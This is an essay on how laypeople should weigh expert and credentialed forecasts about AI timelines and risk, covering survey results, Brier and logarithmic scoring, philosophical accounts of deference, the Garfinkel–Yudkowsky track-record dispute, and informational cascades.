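# Expert deference and credentials in forecasts about artificial intelligence

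## Forecasts about AI, the people who make them, and how they are scored

A strategic AI forecast is a claim about the course or consequences of artificial intelligence, such as when some capability will arrive, what it will do to jobs or governments, or how likely it is to end in disaster. A prediction about a single technical experiment is different because the people who run the experiment can usually check it within weeks. Ministers, investors and students choosing a degree all rely on strategic forecasts. Hardly any of them could check one, but they can choose whom to believe. Philosophers call it deference when someone moves their belief towards another person's because that person holds it, and not because of the arguments. People often choose whom to defer to by titles, prizes and seniority.

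This is difficult because informed people disagree, a problem that predates AI. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts with excellent credentials fundamentally disagreed about how the cold war was going and where it would lead, and he wondered what the word "expert" could mean (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026).

Forecasts of AI in late 2026 also differ widely. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here meant a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports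 that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind a well-known scenario called *AI 2027*. Their forecast is more than a decade earlier than the panel's, though the two targets are similar. Some of the gap is due to timing. The group had just read a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated that the company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The panel had answered six months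 earlier. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his own median for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers had moved from about 2030 to 2027, so anyone who had adopted his earlier figure now held a forecast about three years later than his.

Others draw the opposite lesson from what is happening inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI show that the tasks it manages are much shorter than the popular extrapolations imply.

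Specialists still disagree when they debate each other directly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it at more than 50%. They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI does AI research more efficiently, which produces better AI, all on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo expects the loop to run a long way, but Erdil thinks the evidence for that is thin. A layperson who wanted to settle the matter would need a view on how far such a loop can go.

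Part of the disagreement arises because "AGI" has many definitions. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions when they share definitions and information. (Language models did most of the drafting of their report, for the research organisation RAND, and the human researchers directed and checked it.) If their conclusion is right, consulting experts will not produce a single expert view.

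### Whose forecasts get quoted

Machine learning researchers build and study AI systems, so they should know which methods work and which problems remain unsolved, at least in their own subfield. But that work doesn't teach them how quickly a hospital or a law firm takes up a new tool. Their survey answers also depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median year for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. They add that framing the same definition differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Probably few respondents had a worked-out date in mind.

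The leaders of AI companies see unreleased models, internal measurements and next year's chip budget, which outsiders don't. They also have products to sell and money to raise. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and has a Nobel Prize, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That may be a good reason to speak urgently, but listeners then have to work out how much of what he says is a forecast rather than an effort to persuade them.

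AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could do harm or escape control, and some have spent many years on strategic questions that other specialists encounter only once, in a questionnaire. Paul Christiano is among the most senior. He led work at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), reports Christiano's estimate that on the current course there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Many safety researchers presumably entered the field because they already thought the danger was large, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same agreement in a randomly chosen group.

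Economists know how earlier technologies spread, how long they took to affect productivity, and what happened to wages. But they have no special knowledge of what the next model will be able to do, and an economist who guesses wrong about that will probably misforecast wages too.

Superforecasters are the only group not chosen for their knowledge of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the LEAP survey's white paper, explains that most of them earned the label through top accuracy in an earlier forecasting tournament and the rest through Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasting. They can be expected to check how often similar events have happened, assign sensible probabilities and update them when news arrives. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*,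 found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But that skill at geopolitical forecasting over 300 days may not carry over to forecasts about AI over thirty years. In Todd's (2026) informal scoring, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters underestimated the last eighteen months of AI progress by more than the AI experts did.

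So each group has something the others lack. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers five types of expert and similarly concludes that the groups have different weaknesses and that no group's forecasts look especially reliable.

### Knowledge, credentials, seniority and track record

When people call a forecaster "a leading expert", they may be referring to the person's domain expertise, credentials, seniority or track record. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject. Credentials are public marks of competence given by others, such as degrees, posts, prizes and publications. Seniority is standing that comes from rank, length of work in a field or having founded it. A track record is a person's past forecasts compared with what happened.

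Knowledge of AI, credentials, seniority and a forecasting record tend to go together, but they don't have to. A self-taught programmer who tests new models every evening may know their weaknesses in detail, yet have no degree, no standing and no forecast on record. A chemist who wins a major prize at thirty has an excellent credential, but no knowledge of AI, seniority in the field or record of forecasting it. A business partner who helped found an AI laboratory twenty years ago but never learned the technical side has seniority, so people in the field still return his calls.

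Some AI systems have a forecasting track record but no credentials. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting world events, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, these are general language models without special training on the subjects they forecast. They have no degrees and nobody reports to them, so their only recommendation is that their forecasts were accurate.

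It is easy to miss which of the four a famous person lacks. Geoffrey Hinton has the prizes, the standing of a founder and a knowledge of neural networks that few can match. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, lists that forecast as missed. Hinton was an outsider to the work of a radiology department, which is a different subject from neural networks. Still, a single forecast, right or wrong, is not a track record. The site logs what it calls the loudest public predictions, and a fair record would also have to include less prominent ones, written down before anyone knew the answer.

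### From a forecast to a score

Scoring a forecast requires a probability and an event that somebody can later check. "AGI in two to three years" has neither, unless the speaker adds how sure he is and what would count as AGI. The LEAP definition above is clumsy to read because its writers wanted to leave less room for argument afterwards. Forecasters call a question resolved once its answer is known. The AGI questions have not resolved, so nobody can score those forecasts yet, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

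Forecasters can be scored on calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, and calibration alone is not very useful. Suppose that 50 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Another forecaster gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful.

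The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures the difference. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score on one question is (p − o)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. The forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25; her more useful colleague gets 0.09. (Brier's original formula adds up both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so some published scores are twice as large.)

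The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability p, the score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. The score is zero for someone who was certain and right and negative for everybody else, and scores closer to zero are better.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has probability q but states p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and lower is better. The slope in p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest at p = q. The same calculation for the logarithmic score gives the same answer. The two rules penalize mistakes differently, especially mistakes about events that a forecaster thought very unlikely.

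Take an event to which A gave 2% and B gave 9%.

| | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2%) | 0.960 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.020 |
| B (9%) | 0.828 | 0.0081 | −2.41 | −0.094 |
| Gap | 0.132 | 0.0077 | 1.50 | 0.074 |

Suppose A gave an event a 2% probability, B gave it 9%, and the event happened. The Brier score is based on the distance between each forecast and the outcome, which was 98 percentage points for A and 91 for B, so both scored very badly and B did only slightly better. The logarithmic score compares them by the ratio of their probabilities. B gave the event 4.5 times the probability that A did, so their scores differ by 1.50, the natural logarithm of 4.5.

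The same difference appears if each forecast is raised by one percentage point. Going from 2% to 3% would have improved A's Brier score by about 0.02, and going from 9% to 10% would have improved B's by about as much. On the logarithmic score, A would have gained 0.41 and B only 0.11. The Brier score also has a maximum penalty, and a forecaster at 2% is already close to it. The logarithmic penalty is unlimited, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise the average. This is one practical reason to prefer the Brier score in a tournament with careless entrants.

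The choice between Brier and logarithmic scores matters for AI because many of the interesting questions concern things that most people thought improbable. Lifland and colleagues say that even their most aggressive model-based forecast, less than three months old, had given under 4% to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of some catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. A government would prepare very differently depending on which it believed. If the catastrophe happens, the advisers' Brier scores are close, at 0.998 and 0.903, while their logarithmic scores are far apart, at −6.91 and −3.00.

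B's better score on this question does not make B the better forecaster. Both A and B thought the event would probably not happen, and if it hadn't, A would have scored better by the small margins in the table. If they kept giving 2% and 9% to similar events and none of them happened, A would overtake B after eighteen more questions on the Brier score and after twenty-one on the logarithmic score. In the long run, with the same forecasts, B would do better on the Brier score if more than 5.5% of such events happened, and on the logarithmic score if more than about 4.7% did.

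## When it is reasonable to defer to an expert

Most people who hear a forecast about AI cannot compare forecasters' scores, because the event has not happened yet. They still have to decide how much the forecast should change their own opinion. The simplest case to define is full deference, in which they adopt the forecast as their own opinion.

### Full deference

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster. When she gives rain a probability of 60%, so does he, and he would follow her just as readily to any other figure. Let P(A) be a listener's probability for some claim A. The listener fully defers to an expert on A if, for every value of x,

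P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x.

Philosophers use "credence" to mean degree of belief, and the bar means "given that". Because the rule covers every x, the listener commits to accepting the expert's answer, whatever it is, before hearing it. Someone who adopts an economist's 10% because it matches what he already thought, and who would have rejected 60%, is not deferring to her.

Elga thinks hardly anybody deserves full deference. If his weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser would not deserve absolute trust, because the listener might be wrong about which advisers are good.

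The definition also fails when experts doubt themselves. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. Suppose the best-informed forecaster of AI is only 70% sure that her opinion is the best informed. A listener who takes it as given that her opinion is the best informed must be 100% sure of it, so he cannot match her 70%. A popular repair, adopting the opinions she would have if she learned that she was the expert, is too weak. Dorst and colleagues construct an adviser who always gives 80% probability to the false one of two possibilities, and a listener who knows this can still satisfy the repaired rule.

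They propose instead that a listener defers to an expert when he would rather base any decision on her probabilities than on his own. They prove that this is the same as expecting her estimates to be more accurate than his on every reasonable measure of accuracy. People usually defer this way only on certain questions, trusting a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

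An adviser can deserve this kind of deference even if nobody should copy her numbers. The forum post *local trust* describes a forecaster who is overconfident when she says 75%. Suppose she gives 75% to half of a set of events and 90% to the other half, and these happen 70% and 95% of the time. A listener who can't tell the events apart gives each one 82.5%. He can buy a ticket for each event that costs 80p and pays £1 if the event happens. If he relies on his own estimate, he buys every ticket and gains an average of 2.5p per event. If he lets her choose, she buys only when she says 90%, and he gains an average of 7.5p per event. At any other price, she does at least as well as he would. So he should let her choose, even though he should believe 70% when she says 75%.

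### More information or better judgement

An expert may deserve deference because she has more information or because she is better at reasoning from it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2017), in *The Double Life of Probability*, credits this distinction to the philosopher Ned Hall (*Two mistakes about credence and chance*, 2004), who calls the first kind a "database expert" and the second an "analyst expert". In a criminal court, an eyewitness is a database expert. The judge relies on her because she saw the crime, even if she is poor at weighing evidence. A mental health specialist is an analyst expert, whom the judge trusts to interpret the evidence even if she knows less about the crime than he does.

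The simple formula works for a database expert, who has all the relevant evidence that the listener has and more. It can fail for an analyst, because the listener may know something that she doesn't. In Elga's example, he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who has no idea, gives rain 5%. He should not adopt her 5%. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. If Q stands for the expert's probabilities and X for the listener's extra information, the rule becomes

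P(A | the expert's probabilities are Q) = Q(A | X).

An engineer who has watched an unreleased model do a week of research is a database expert on AI, because she has evidence that others lack. Once the model is public, a listener needs some other reason to defer to her. Superforecasters are closer to analysts, so a listener has to check what they knew when they answered. For instance, the LEAP panel answered before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, so anyone who has read that estimate should want to know what the panel would say after reading it.

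### Giving an opinion some weight

Full deference is rarely reasonable, so most listeners should move only part of the way toward an expert's view. For example, a listener gives a 30% chance to AI automating most AI research by 2030, and a researcher tells him that it will. He thinks there is an 80% chance she would say so if it were true and a 40% chance if it were false. Because her statement is twice as likely if the claim is true, Bayes' rule doubles his odds from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises his probability to 46%. If she were equally likely to say it either way, he should not change his estimate.

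Elga argues that a listener should not give his own view extra weight just because it is his. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident that he was right each time they disagreed, he would end up almost certain that he was the better judge without ever learning a result. So a listener should trust himself over an adviser only as far as he would have expected, before thinking about the question, to be the one who was right if they disagreed.

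Deferring to experts doesn't require accepting absurd answers. Elga uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $28, and the other says $280. The first friend can reasonably trust his own answer, because he would have expected beforehand to be right in any disagreement where the other's answer seemed insane to him. Some listeners find Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence within a year similarly absurd. But few laypeople have experience with AI comparable to a diner's lifetime of restaurant bills, so their reaction is weaker evidence that the expert is wrong.

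Elga deliberately leaves open how a listener should judge an adviser's quality. He says only that the question is huge and differs from one subject to another.

### What a novice can go on

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) examines how a novice who doesn't trust his own opinion on a subject can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has both a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. He lists five kinds of evidence that might show the novice which expert to believe: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, other people's appraisals of the two (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are relevant to a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, but each is weaker evidence there than in Goldman's own examples.

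Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice has no way to check it and exoteric if he can. Claims about how far the feedback loop that Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated can run are esoteric, but the novice can still watch how the two sides argue. If one speaker answers every point and the other never manages to, Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are sound. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies because well-coached witnesses give those too. Forecasters who have done the same interview many times also give such replies. On research automation, an honest expert may have no good answer to an objection because the evidence doesn't exist yet. And many forecasts reach the public as a bare number, with no argument to judge.

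The novice might instead count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman's objection is that they may not have made up their own minds. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and uses Bayes' rule to show that they add nothing. Let X mean that the first expert believes A, and Y that the second does. The first opinion multiplies the novice's odds on A by P(X | A) / P(X | not A), which was 2 in the example above. The second opinion then multiplies them by

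P(Y | X and A) / P(Y | X and not A).

If the second expert always follows the first, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1, and the odds don't change. An expert who agrees with the first only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if that percentage is the same whether A is true or false. In the earlier example, a second researcher who was as reliable as the first and had worked independently would raise the listener's confidence from 46% to 63%, while a follower would leave it at 46%.

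The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she might have caught the first one's mistake, either because she had evidence of her own or because she checked the first expert's reasoning. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle certainly has an exception for followers who choose their leader well. If they tend to pick leaders who turn out to be right, they are more likely to have followed this one if the leader's claim is true than if it is false, so their agreement is some evidence for the claim. But the novice would need some reason to think that they chose well.

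Many people who forecast the automation of research read the same few measurements, such as METR's, as well as one another's forecasts. Ten people who say 2028 may be relying on only two or three independent judgements, and fewer still if the junior ones defer to the senior ones. Goldman advises considering how reliable and how independent the members of each camp are, and he notes that a smaller camp can outweigh a larger one. For example, he would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

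Credentials have a similar weakness because, on Goldman's account, they are a form of agreement. Examiners pass students who have mastered the methods the examiners consider fundamental and who accept what they consider the basic facts. If the examiners are wrong, the credential shows only that the student agrees with them. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, where credentials matter a great deal but Dawes found the expertise behind them very doubtful. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can do machine learning research, but much weaker evidence that she can predict when machines will be able to do it, since her examiners didn't test her on that and didn't know the answer themselves.

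Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to study drugs that already look promising. But a reader of a favourable report should still check who paid for it.

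The same ratio shows how much to discount a forecaster with a conflict of interest. If the head of an AI company would tell investors that automated research is close whether or not it is, his statement has a ratio near 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate. It is not evidence for the opposite. He need not be lying, since Goldman points out that interests can also distort sincere opinions. If he instead told investors that automated research was twenty years away, they should give his forecast far more weight, because it would go against his interests.

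It can be hard to tell which way experts' interests bias their forecasts. Talk of imminent automation attracts investors but may also attract regulators. Safety organisations raise money partly by warning of danger, and some sceptics make a living from their scepticism. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, for instance when researchers competing for funds exaggerate to outsiders how strong their evidence is. A novice who compares experts within that field will not detect the shared bias.

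Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later, because esoteric claims, which only specialists can assess, can become exoteric, meaning that anyone can assess them. In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see, and a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now starts. Such successes are convincing partly because they are hard to achieve by luck. A mechanic has many possible repairs to choose from, whereas a guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right.

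Novices can check astronomers' record because astronomers have predicted many eclipses by the same method. AI will automate AI research only once, if at all, and forecasts of that event can't be scored until they are no longer needed. Until then, a novice has to rely on forecasters' records on other questions, which may not show how accurate they are on this one. Goldman also suggests that an expert with a proven record can vouch for people she has trained or assessed, but this requires at least one expert who already has such a record.

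Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, and it also doubts that they can reliably reach a better-justified judgement by assessing the experts.

### The case for deferring to AI experts

The usual argument for deferring to AI experts has four premises: the experts know more about the subject than laypeople do, the question falls within their expertise, a layperson can tell who they are, and they say what they believe. If all four are true, a layperson who moves towards the experts' forecasts should usually end up closer to the truth.

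The philosopher Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgement counts as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. On this view, knowing more about AI is not enough to make a researcher's forecasts evidence. Mizrahi notes that pundits seem to have done badly on the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. By Goldman's definition, someone with slightly fewer false beliefs than everybody else is still not an expert, and possibly nobody is an expert on when research will be automated. The best reply is that a layperson only needs someone more accurate than himself, even if that person isn't a true expert. That justifies some deference, but not much if the experts are only slightly more accurate. Researchers can measure how much more accurate the experts are, at least on questions that have resolved.

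Even if experts know a great deal, a forecast may fall outside what they know. Johnston, writing about intelligence analysts in *Reducing Analytic Error*, claims that expert forecasts are unreliable precisely because expertise is specific. When AI research will be automated depends on chip supply, electricity, investors' patience and perhaps legislation, as well as on algorithms. Researchers' inconsistent answers to the 2023 survey suggest that many of them had no settled knowledge to draw on. A defender of deference can reply that the case for deferring is strongest on research automation, since AI researchers know what their own work involves. A layperson could also divide the question, asking researchers which tasks the next systems will manage and economists how fast companies will adopt them. Peter Sandman, who writes about risk communication, warns in *Expert Disagreement* (2017) that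 technical experts deserve no special credibility on values and policy. So it may be reasonable to defer to a researcher on what AI can do but not on whether to regulate it.

Goldman traces the doubt about identifying experts to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man who is not a doctor could tell a real one from a pretender. All five kinds of evidence are weak for AI forecasts, and people also tend to use a sixth, which is whether the expert agrees with them. In Elga's example of two friends with opposite politics, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and other questions connected to abortion, so she doesn't regard Beth as her equal on that subject. Elga defends Ann, but someone who judges AI forecasters by whether they share his views on chips or on the danger will mostly defer to people who already agree with him.

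A layperson can usually tell that a group knows more than he does, and can defer to the group without finding the single best expert. That works well when its members roughly agree. But the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project disagree widely about AGI, so a layperson who can identify both groups still has to decide how much weight to give each.

Experts may choose their words for effect, as Demis Hassabis has admitted doing, or may not have formed a belief of their own. Sandman points out that most expert opinion is second-hand, because experts who haven't read the key studies repeat what other experts say about them. He also thinks that ideology, peer pressure and a wish to be consistent bias experts, just as money does, so he recommends that anyone trying to convince sceptics find an expert who leans towards the sceptics' side.

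The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting their honest probabilities, which is a good reason to prefer a scored forecast to an interview. But a researcher who says in 2026 that AI will not automate her job before 2045 may have retired before anyone can score her forecast, and until then she may feel pressure to say what her colleagues find acceptable.

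## Deference to senior figures among AI safety researchers

AI safety is young enough that many of its founders still work in it, and they are often the colleagues whose approval matters most. They chose the questions that other researchers now try to answer and wrote the first arguments about them. Several went on to run research organisations or advise the foundations that fund the work. A newcomer may learn the subject from a senior person's essays and later ask that person for a job or a grant.

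There are good reasons to give extra weight to the views of senior AI safety researchers. Hardly any forecasts about AI catastrophe have resolved, so people can't judge these researchers by their forecasting records, and someone who has spent twenty years on a question has probably encountered most of the objections. Garfinkel accepts this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). If he had ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology, he would want to know what people who had already studied the question believed, rather than spend the time learning chemistry.

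Garfinkel also gives reasons to discount pioneers. They may be attached to their own theory, and some people reach an idea first because they become confident before the evidence is in. People who first dismissed an idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, for example, came to take AI risk seriously and then published an analysis of why he hadn't before. Garfinkel would still defer a little more to a pioneer than to an otherwise similar person.

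### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky

Garfinkel's post is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very senior in AI safety but has no conventional academic credentials. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the idea that misaligned AI could kill everyone. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated this outcome as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought the essay frightened many readers without offering a significant new argument for that conclusion, and he inferred that they must have been deferring to Yudkowsky. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words on the difficulty of alignment shortly before the essay, and that these might have persuaded readers.

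Garfinkel recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments but giving his probability no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He based this on six examples from Yudkowsky's past.

Two of Yudkowsky's early forecasts failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a large part of why the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded. In 2001, Yudkowsky's small team expected to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

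Three more examples concerned questions that were still open. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a few programmers with a deep insight and very little computing power to write an AI that would improve itself and abruptly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since been central to AI progress, though he also praised the CYC project, which now looks like a dead end. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps and depended too much on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Later Yudkowsky relied on mathematical theorems about consistent preferences, which Garfinkel thinks reveal little about how real AI systems will behave. Finally, as far as Garfinkel could find, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

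Garfinkel's post drew a long and sometimes angry discussion. One commenter objected that half of the examples were more than fifteen years old, and that Yudkowsky's website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The team had also called its 2001 estimate "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Another commenter answered that disowning a bad forecast doesn't remove it from someone's record. That is true, but an old mistake is weaker evidence about a forecaster's current judgement if he has worked out why he made it. In a later dialogue, Yudkowsky mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who got his dates wrong in 1999, and says that almost nobody was attaching probabilities to such forecasts then. Garfinkel had wanted something more specific, such as what Yudkowsky learned from the nanotechnology scare and how he applied it to AI.

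Critics also objected to Garfinkel's choice of examples. Garfinkel had said that they were cherry-picked and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, but he thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. The first commenter claimed to be able to write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible and has supplied much of AI safety's staff and money. The objection is serious because almost anyone who publishes bold claims for twenty years will have some embarrassing ones, and a list of the worst doesn't show whether Yudkowsky was less accurate than his colleagues. A fair comparison would need everybody's forecasts on the same questions, which nobody in the dispute had.

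In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had been right about what mattered most, because he saw early that AI risk was a serious problem. Ngo said that people with cleaner records had often made no big claims, and that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought people should defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, and correct for the overconfidence separately.

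Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily give unusually reliable probability estimates. By 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Ngo doubted that the exact figure mattered much, and illustrated this with a calculation about whether to fund Yudkowsky's research. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind it and Ngo is 10% sure. Ngo halves the 90% to allow for overconfidence, then averages the resulting 45% with his own 10%, weighting them 30% and 70%. He gets 20.5%, about twice his own estimate, and he thinks a factor of two rarely decides a grant in such an uncertain field.

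The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the differences could be far larger. If AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic would make a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000, but at 50% it would do so in half of them. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, and that he used 99.99% only by assuming that his own claims were never too pessimistic. Even at 95%, work on pandemics would lose 95% of its value. Ngo's approach therefore suits a researcher choosing which ideas to explore, but a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics needs the probability of extinction.

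Garfinkel later added a note conceding that the post did too little to support its main claim, because he had never properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience. He said he should have explained that he chose the examples that first came to mind after reading old essays and mailing lists. He also said he might drop the example about consistent preferences, since commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of it.

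Garfinkel still believed that Yudkowsky was substantially biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers. He also denied that Yudkowsky's good influence on the world was a reason to defer to him. He thought Yudkowsky's beliefs would deserve exactly as much trust if Yudkowsky had published nothing and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. One commenter disagreed, arguing that Yudkowsky's choice to publish those ideas showed that he knew which ones were important.

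Two failed forecasts from his youth are too few to measure his accuracy at forty, but they do support some caution about his most extreme numbers, as even Ngo accepted. One participant thought hardly anyone had been more worth listening to about AI risk between 2004 and 2014, and suggested moving towards "we're probably doomed" without adopting a 99% chance of doom.

### Information cascades and double counting

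Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he found more compelling than anything in Garfinkel's list. But if people moved because they deferred to Yudkowsky, their agreement is not much evidence that he was right. Commenters had a similar argument about whether Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, should count as a second opinion. One said he should, because he had entered the field much later and reached roughly the same probability of doom for roughly the same reasons. Another replied that he probably couldn't have become director if he had disagreed. Soares's opinion still has some value as evidence, since he may have formed it before MIRI considered him for the post. But an organisation that promotes people who share its founder's outlook will have leaders who agree with the founder whether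 or not he is right.

In 1992 economists showed how a whole group can end up following one or two people even when everyone in it reasons sensibly. Abhijit Banerjee published one model of this. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another and called the result an informational cascade.

In their basic model, people announce, one after another, whether they expect some AI capability to arrive by 2030. At the start, they all consider yes and no equally likely. Each has some private evidence that points to the right answer 75% of the time, and each hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. The first person gives the answer her evidence supports. If the second person's evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

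Suppose the first two people both say yes. The third person knows that the first had evidence for yes, which makes yes three times as likely as no. The second person's announcement is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. He would say yes 87.5% of the time if yes were right and 62.5% of the time if it were wrong, so his announcement multiplies the odds by 1.4, bringing them to 4.2 to 1. If the third person's own evidence points to no, the odds fall to 1.4 to 1, still in favour of yes. So she says yes whatever her evidence is, and everybody after her does the same for the same reason.

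From then on, announcements add no evidence. Even if a thousand people say yes, a listener who understands the process should stay at odds of 4.2 to 1, or 81%. In this model, the group settles on the wrong answer 19% of the time. If eleven people instead wrote down what their own evidence suggested before hearing anyone else, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time.

The first speakers have the most influence in this model only because they spoke first. In AI safety, the first speakers were the field's founders. Real researchers also give reasons and probabilities, so their colleagues learn more than a yes or no, and a complete cascade is less likely. But listeners who don't know who copied whom can still become far too confident.

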